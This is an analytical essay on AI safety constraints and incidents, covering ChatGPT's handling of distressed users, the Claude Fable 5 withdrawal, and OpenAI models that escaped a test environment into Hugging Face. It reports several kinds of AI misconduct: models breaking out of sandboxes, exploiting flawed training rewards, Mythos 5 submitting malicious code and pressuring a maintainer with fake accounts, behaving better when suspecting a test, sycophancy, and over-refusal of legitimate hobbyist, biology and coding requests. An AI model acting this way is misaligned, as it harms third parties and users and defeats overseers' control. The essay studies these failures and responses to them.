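Suppose a request could serve an honest or a dangerous purpose. A fully detailed answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give that. But a very helpful answer that broke the rules slightly, with a safety score of 0.7, would earn 0.7 and beat the safe one. To prevent this,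 a developer has to make the grader penalize small violations heavily.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether a request sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled one that did, and it is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A user can now get a broad overview of how car thieves work, but one who announces an intention to hurt someone should still get a refusal.

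OpenAI tested the new safety-training method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It compared o3 with GPT-5, and then, in a controlled comparison, two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In the controlled comparison, the new method made answers safer when a request had both harmless and harmful uses, and about equally safe when a request was plainly harmless or malicious. In both comparisons, the remaining mistakes were less severe and the safe answers were more helpful. This is fairly good evidence, mainly because of the controlled comparison. But OpenAI designed the method, wrote the rules and did much of the grading with its own models, and it measured helpfulness only among answers that the grader had judged safe.

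The method can also make a model stricter. GPT-5 declined to give the firework specifications even in response to the innocent phrasing that o3 had answered, and instead offered safety standards and a checklist of questions for suppliers. An honest hobbyist would have got more from o3. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by other researchers, combines the two approaches. It doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

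### ChatGPT and users in distress

OpenAI's hardest problem of this kind has been how ChatGPT treats people who are mentally unwell. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and users found that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

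Restoring the previous version removed the new fault with almost no drawbacks. But the most serious complaints concern versions that preceded the update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It then began passing sensitive conversations to slower reasoning models, and in September it introduced parental controls. Some adults complained that ChatGPT switched models whenever they mentioned their feelings.

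On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern about mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had none. He said OpenAI had mitigated the serious issues and could relax the limits in most cases. He promised a more personable ChatGPT within weeks and erotica for verified adults in December.

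OpenAI kept the first promise in November, when it released GPT-5.1 with a warmer tone and a choice of personalities. It delayed the second into 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. In January 2026, OpenAI also began estimating users' ages and applying its restrictions for teenagers to accounts that seemed to belong to them. In February, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite protests from users who had grown attached to it.

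Altman's complaint about lost usefulness is plausible, because even a large number of people in danger can be a tiny share of users. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 9 million people, about 8 million of them by mistake. Those mistakes are probably acceptable if a flag only leads to a gentler answer and a helpline number, but they matter much more if it ends the conversation or alerts a parent.

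### The case that the limits were too weak

The Raine family's lawyers say that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to crisis lines but also kept discussing methods of suicide with him. In an amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI weakened its rules in May 2024 by replacing an instruction to refuse such conversations with one to stay in them. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. These are allegations, and a lawsuit can't show how often ChatGPT helped someone through a crisis, but OpenAI's admission about long conversations supports the central complaint.

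Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times that the company should prove it had fixed the problems before loosening any limits. OpenAI published some results 13 days after Altman's announcement. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its latest model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower, since OpenAI chose hard cases. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it, and it had not said in advance what score would justify relaxing the limits.

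A stricter filter on single messages would also have missed part of the fault, because it grew worse as conversations went on. Microsoft had a milder version of this problem in 2023 and capped the length of every chat. OpenAI instead reminded people to take breaks during long sessions, but reminders are much easier to ignore than a cap. A firm cap for users who show signs of distress would address the problem more directly, but it could also cut someone off when they most need help, so it would need a way to transfer the conversation to a human.

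## Case records of frontier AI incidents and the responses to them

Until 2025, most restrictions on chatbots limited what a model would say. In the summer of 2026, restrictions began to apply to whole models, when the US government forced one off the market three days after launch and OpenAI halted some of its own training. Much of the evidence on these cases comes from the companies involved, which have a stake in how people judge the responses.

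### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 had much stricter safeguards so that the public could use it. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

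The government's stated reason was national security. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users would "jailbreak" the models, using unusual prompts to get past their safeguards. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account in which Amazon's chief executive told officials that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had declined a White House request to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

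Anthropic says the order rested on a misunderstanding. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

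If that is right, the withdrawal did almost nothing to stop this particular misuse, because an attacker could have switched to another model. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested only what Amazon had reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had also been attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Xander Davies of the institute wrote that its team had a working jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, and two days later had one that sometimes worked over several steps. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but the institute's result was a better reason for concern than Amazon's. It isn't clear whether the institute's result influenced the order.

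Export controls were poorly suited to the fault. The technique worked for anyone who typed it, so a ban on foreigners would have left it available to American criminals. The order stopped the technique only because Anthropic could not apply the ban as written.

A short halt was still defensible given what officials knew. Amazon had reported a bypass, a government laboratory was making progress on a broader one, and Anthropic had reportedly refused to act voluntarily. A halt of nearly three weeks is harder to justify, because it should not take that long to check whether weaker models can do the same. The government also did not announce what would end the halt. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which gives the next developer little idea of what it would have to show. CyberScoop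 quotes Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration, on the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

The evidence of disruption caused by the order is mostly anecdotal. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight while using the model for vital research. Comparing this disruption with the harm the order prevented would require estimates of both.

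### What Italy's ban on ChatGPT cost

Economists measured the effects of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The ban lasted most of April, and programmers in other European countries, who kept their access, could serve as a comparison group.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so part of the recovery probably came from people evading the ban. In a later version with more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The large early drop is therefore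 weak evidence of how much a ban reduces productivity.

Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) studied share prices during Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT. Shares of Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones. That gap seems too large to be explained by the loss of one chatbot for a month. Investors may have feared longer restrictions, or other news may have hit the same companies.

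Italy's ban on ChatGPT did little about the data breach that preceded it, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug. It did address the authority's wider complaints, such as the lack of an age check and a clear notice about how OpenAI used people's data. Italy also handled the lifting of restrictions better than the US government did three years later. Less than two weeks into the ban, the authority published the changes OpenAI had to make by 30 April, and ChatGPT returned once the company had made enough of them.

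Neither study measures any benefit from better privacy, so they don't show whether the ban was worthwhile. They also cover a period when few people relied on these tools. A similar outage in 2026 could be much more disruptive, or less so if users can easily switch to a rival.

### Fable 5's new filters

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

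Fable 5 had already launched with an unusually large "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. A technique that gets only slightly past the classifier therefore reaches only requests in this band. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique got no further.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the new classifier mostly moves the work from one model to another. The block would be more useful if attackers could have extended the technique to abilities that only Fable 5 has, and it probably helped to get the controls lifted. As protection against what Amazon found, it looks excessive because it interrupts programmers more often and barely hinders attackers.

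Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the purpose of the new classifier is unclear.

Fable 5's biology filter was a precaution, not a response to an incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A user who asked about a lab result would get an answer from a less capable model instead. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the filter.

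On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the filter with a narrower one. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's testing, biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Work that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, remains blocked, so professional researchers still can't use Fable 5 for much of what they do.

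This is a good example of a broad interim constraint that its makers later narrowed. But the 85% reduction could mean that the filter became more accurate or only that it became more lenient. As with over-refusal tests, outsiders would also need to know what share of harmful and dual-use requests the filter caught before and after the change to tell which happened. Anthropic wrote that the new filter still generally catches these requests, but did not give those shares.

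### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute in June was partly about how bad Amazon's finding was, and there was no accepted way to measure that. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. As Anthropic set out in an early version, reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- *Capability gain*: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
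- *Breadth*: on how many different tasks or targets does it work?
- *Ease of weaponization*: how much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- *Discoverability*: how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational.

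Anthropic says Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would probably have scored 0. The company whose model the government withdrew thus helped write a scale on which the withdrawal looks unnecessary. An attacker's gain over existing tools is still the right thing to measure when deciding whether to block a particular model.

The baseline is a more serious weakness. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have scored high, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. Suppose three companies release models that can all find a new kind of flaw, and all three have weak safeguards. A jailbreak of any one model scores zero because the other two are available.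 Each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing, although together they have made the ability available to everyone. This would be a form of normalisation of deviance. A regulator could guard against it by tracking how the baseline rises.

The moving baseline does have one advantage. If reviewers rescored old jailbreaks every few months, developers could use a falling score to decide when to remove the filters they had added in response.

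A fairly simple outside test of the scale could have reviewers from several companies and governments score the same 50 jailbreaks independently. Researchers could then check how often the reviewers agreed and whether attackers had used the high-scoring jailbreaks more. UK and US government testers have examined Fable 5's safeguards, but that tested the model's defences, not the scale. In September, OpenAI also said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

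### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided, one workload at a time, which could safely resume.

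OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety.

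The incident was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. Under its safety policy, the company had committed to pausing development if a model reached that level of capability. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

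OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* recounts that in late May an internal team saw models access the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged related activity, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. The break-in peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own models were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accepts that some of these signals could have led the company to respond earlier.

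| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Models under test could reach the internet | Stronger isolation, designed so that one compromised service does not open a way out |
| Monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools | Monitoring of all such training and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved |
| Staff saw an alert and let the test continue | Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
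| Training sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment | Reward systems meant to detect and discourage this, and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training |

These changes address the mechanisms that failed. The 30-minute rule is the most interesting because it requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. If both limits hold, a dangerous run should end within about an hour of detection, compared with the week it took OpenAI to learn what its models had done.

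The rule will work only if false alerts are rare enough that staff keep taking alerts seriously. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of alerts or the share that are false.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it watches. If running the models accounts for half of a training run's computing, monitoring adds 10% to the run's total. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. These are large sums but easy to justify for a company whose models have just broken into another firm, and isolation and monitoring can protect against many other faults.

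### Whether the changes worked

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that testers gave models the hardest tasks from the July test, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran. Zero attempts in 100 tests would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of at least one attempt over 1,000 runs, and about 700 copies of the models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison also leaves out the model mainly responsible in July, which was an internal research prototype, not GPT-5.6 Sol.

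OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. The models ran with reduced safeguards so that researchers could measure their full abilities. That justifies turning off a model's refusals during a test, but not running it without a system that can stop a break-out. Uber made a similar mistake when it tested its cars with Volvo's own emergency braking switched off. If OpenAI is right, keeping a system on to stop break-outs might have prevented the harm at much less expense than the pause. The pause was still reasonable as an interim measure, since in late July nobody knew how far the problem extended.

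Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 records of the models' activity, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the models. This makes it hard to judge how much of the models' behaviour was due to those instructions.

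OpenAI's exit criteria were also vague. It restarted the large run after meeting "new safety and security requirements", but did not publish a measurable standard that outsiders could check. It warned Astra's future users that the new checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, and that it expected more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. Astra is therefore a successor system whose restrictions come partly from an incident that did not involve it.

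### Other tests that reached real systems

Other developers soon disclosed incidents too. Meta said that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Midway through that period, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

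Anthropic's September assessment of its four cases describes two faults. The testers had told the models that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models also discounted signs that the systems were real. Checking the network before each test would address the first fault and take very little effort compared with a pause in training. But it would not correct the models' recklessness in discounting those signs, which could also affect their ordinary work.

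The UK AI Security Institute has better evidence on the models' part in such incidents because it reran one of its own. In a July test with internet access on and security safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. When its researchers reran the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

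The institute's replay suggests that responding to Anthropic's cases by telling models more clearly when a target is real would be a misdirected constraint, at least for Mythos 5, because the model already had that information. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect better behaviour under observation. In Anthropic's cases, believing that nothing was real seems to have made models more reckless, so it is hard to predict how a model that tends to suspect a test would behave outside one.

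METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count shows that such failures are not a one-time accident, but calculating their rate would also require the number of runs without incident.

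### How organisations usually respond

Few AI incidents involve models breaking into companies. Popchanovska and colleagues give a broader picture of what organisations do after a failure. They collected 9,705 incident entries and classified 6,893 of them, using a language model to extract the reported responses and sort them into categories.

One study of AI incident databases found that an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk left out much of what happens in practice. It added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Depending on the database, 77% to 81% of the classified entries included at least one response from these new categories.

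| Database | Responses recorded | Share in the four new categories |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 4,218 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC | 4,500 | 37.1% |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 15,276 | 41.9% |

Popchanovska and colleagues count denial as its own type of response because it can prolong harm by delaying the feedback that regulators and the public need. This helps researchers study undercorrection, which otherwise leaves little evidence. But their method counts a promise the same as a completed repair, so a company that announces a ban and never enforces it would be recorded the same way as one that does.

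### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the US government order a powerful AI system to shut down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

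After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what had happened, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

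*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a remedy for the summer's two main events, the Hugging Face incident and the Fable 5 episode, in the second of which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law". Lieu argues that officials need clear authority and a clear process. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

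Kate Klonick, a law professor, thinks the bill addresses the wrong problem. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she argues that OpenAI described a failure of its own containment as proof of how powerful its models were, and that Congress accepted the description. A kill switch is a remedy for a machine that nobody can control, but in her view the incident revealed an ordinary company that had turned off its safeguards, built its test environment badly and exposed another firm to harm without outside oversight. She would require incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that a poor rule would be hard to replace, as with the cookie notices that websites still display.

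The text of the bill supports much of her criticism. It defines a serious incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face incident began in a structured test. A lawyer could reply that the test stopped being structured once the models left their environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not offer to anyone, so the bill might not have covered it anyway.

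The bill would not allow an emergency order over Fable 5 either. Such an order requires roughly ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model that resists shutdown, hides its actions or pursues a goal of its own. None of these happens when a user tricks a model into finding software flaws. Read literally, the revenue test would also exempt a new model during its first year, because the model earned nothing in the year before its launch. The Secretary could change the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but the bill does not explicitly let the Secretary change the definition of an incident.

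Both companies had a kill switch. Anthropic turned off two models worldwide as soon as the order arrived, and OpenAI stopped its research runs once it knew what they had done. Until then, OpenAI did not know it needed to stop them. The 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped it find out sooner, since OpenAI went public a day after finding the evidence.

Timing may explain the mismatch. The text on Lieu's website carries a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the bill was not originally a response to the Hugging Face incident. It makes more sense as a precaution against a future system that a company can't or won't turn off. For that purpose, a shutdown capability would be a small burden for the protection it offers, and the bill's process for emergency orders improves on export controls. However, the bill sets neither an expiry date for an order nor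 a condition for lifting it.

Klonick's diagnosis also needs some correction. She wrote in July, before OpenAI published its finding that training had sometimes rewarded the models for exploiting flaws, or the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack the surrounding systems. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but the models would still have tended to exploit flaws. Audits of testing practices would address this only if they examined how a company trains its models as well as where it runs them.

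Lieu argued in August that Congress needed to pass the 'AI Kill Switch' bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, newly elected as House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He was also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would come closer to what Klonick proposes.

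## Arguments over how to respond to serious AI incidents

In response to the order that took Fable 5 off the market and the bill to require a kill switch, some critics fear that officials will shut down useful AI systems without good reason, while others expect companies and governments to ignore most warnings. Anthropic has argued since 2024 that governments could avoid hasty, badly designed rules by writing better ones before an accident.

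### Orders without published reasons

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had already opposed an "FDA for AI", an agency that would license advanced models much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Two days after the Fable 5 order, they argued in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (Chilson and Thierer, 2026) that the order was worse than such an agency. They compared the order to the FDA telling everyone, without explanation, to stop drinking milk.

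Critics of government orders to withdraw AI models mainly predict that companies will hold back new models if they can't tell what might lead to such an order. They also point out that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, so a government that can withdraw a model over any vulnerability can withdraw every model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that once such an order has been issued, any later administration could use the same power against an inconvenient company without showing that anyone was harmed.

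These are strong objections to how the government acted but weaker ones to strict limits, because a government could publish its criteria, explain its reasons and still halt models often. Chilson and Thierer themselves want Congress to pass a safety law with clear standards. They also wrote too soon after the order to have evidence that companies were delaying models. Although every model has vulnerabilities, one that helped users make a biological weapon would justify a halt.

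LawAI, a legal research group, published a commentary complaining that some writers accept targeted rules against AI catastrophes in principle but oppose each actual bill, such as New York's RAISE Act. The commentary is about other writers, but one could also ask Chilson and Thierer which bill they would accept. Critics can consistently reject several bad bills, but if they never name an acceptable one, they are in effect defending whatever officials improvise after the next incident.

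### Why a warning may change little

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, fears the opposite. Many people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", a limited disaster that will persuade governments to act. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

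In her view, a warning works only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and know what to do next. A comment under her post quotes the writer Gwern, who made a related point about Bing's hostile chatbot. He argued that people can always dismiss a near miss as a minor bug that engineers have patched, because by definition it does little harm.

The history of nuclear accidents gives her some support. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, countries had agreed on two binding conventions, with the help of an international agency that already had the staff to draft them. The 2011 Fukushima accident has the same severity rating but led only to a non-binding international action plan. The size of an accident evidently doesn't determine the response, though it's impossible to tell from two cases which other difference mattered.

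Events in 2026 fit only part of Elmore's prediction. The Hugging Face incident got attention quickly, with a bill in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure and a Senate hearing in September. But the bill's sponsors had drafted it earlier, and it might not have covered the incident. Lawmakers largely responded to the warning with a remedy they already had. Elmore's proposal to teach the public in advance that the right default is to pause has a similar problem, because people who expect a particular danger tend to see it in an ambiguous accident.

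In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations often know about a hazard before a disaster and fail to act on it. For example, a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. Kroll and colleagues see similar conditions in AI companies that reward releases, give safety reviewers no veto and treat good test scores as proof of safety.

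Their examples are all disasters, so they can't show how often organisations ignore a warning and nothing happens. Kroll and colleagues also disagree with Elmore about what needs correcting. She wants to stop work that could lead to a dangerous superintelligence, while they think a focus on hypothetical future AI distracts from how companies build and run today's systems. A constraint that satisfied one side could therefore seem misdirected to the other.

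Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If models are safe mainly because of their limited capabilities, a year without a disaster is poor evidence that a more capable model will be safe.

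### Rules written in advance

On 31 October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing harm. The eighteen months ended at the end of April 2026, six weeks before the Fable 5 order.

A new law would not necessarily have prevented the order, although the prediction looks successful. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, had been in force since January, but the Commerce Department relied on older export-control powers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the department cited a power to set "interim controls" on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, even though the order covered foreigners from all countries. A new law would prevent this kind of improvisation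 only if officials had to use its procedure instead of the older ones.

Early rules can also target the wrong risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, concedes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. By June 2026, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to justify compulsory testing and letting the government block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

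Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* says scepticism is warranted whenever the head of an established firm asks for more regulation. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* suggests that even the order against Fable 5 could help the company, because other firms now want a more predictable legal process.

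It is reasonable to suspect a company's motives when it proposes rules for its own industry, but a company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would exempt most start-ups, because its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic would have to obey the rules too, but they could still favour the largest companies. If testing cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.2% of one earning $10 billion. A government could reduce this advantage by paying for some of the tests and having people outside the leading companies design them.

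### The argument from irreversible harm

People who favour strict limits often point out that the worst AI disasters would be irreversible. A constraint that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points. In general, a constraint is worthwhile when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *C* is the cost of the constraint, *L* is the loss from the disaster and *d* is the reduction in the disaster's probability. When the loss is this large, almost any constraint can look worthwhile.

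But the constraint helps only if it lowers the probability. If it acts on the wrong mechanism, *d* is zero, and so is the benefit, however large *L* is. If it adds risk, perhaps by keeping a useful model from people who defend hospitals against hackers, a larger *L* makes the expected harm larger. A constraint that raised the probability by 0.01 percentage points would add $1 billion of expected damage to its $1 billion cost.

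Whether the $1 billion constraint is worthwhile also depends on how likely the disaster is without it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the constraint has to remove a tenth of the risk to justify its cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, removing the risk completely would be worth only $100 million. Nobody can measure such small probabilities for AI, so the argument depends on whether there is a plausible route to disaster that the constraint would block.

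The irreversibility of a catastrophe is a better argument for a temporary halt, which people can later lift, than for a permanent rule. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause the $10 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $10 billion. Each month of delay costs $1 billion, and each month of testing has an even chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The first month of testing is then worth $5 billion, the second $2.5 billion and the third $1.25 billion. The fourth is worth only about $0.6 billion, less than the delay costs, so the halt should end after three months if the tests have found nothing.

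### Interim limits that expire

An emergency order could lapse after 30 days unless the government published evidence for renewing it. It could also state a condition for lifting it early, such as a finding that weaker public models can already do the same thing. Constraints tend to last because nobody wants the blame for removing them, and an expiry date would address that.

Even if an order had an expiry date, officials might renew it out of habit, a company could withhold evidence until it expired, or a real dancould outlast the deadline. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help with habit, and pausing the deadline while a company withheld records would remove its reason to stall. An expiry date would not fix a poorly targeted order. The digital-rights group EFF objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls, and that objection would have applied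 equally to a 30-day order.

There is unusual agreement about the procedure for blocking AI models. Anthropic, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, says that any power to block models should be part of a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Chilson and Thierer, who distrust Anthropic's motives, ask for much the same. An article in Lawfare also calls for meaningful standards and a defined process. But they could still disagree about how much danger justifies a halt.

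### Investigation before permanent rules

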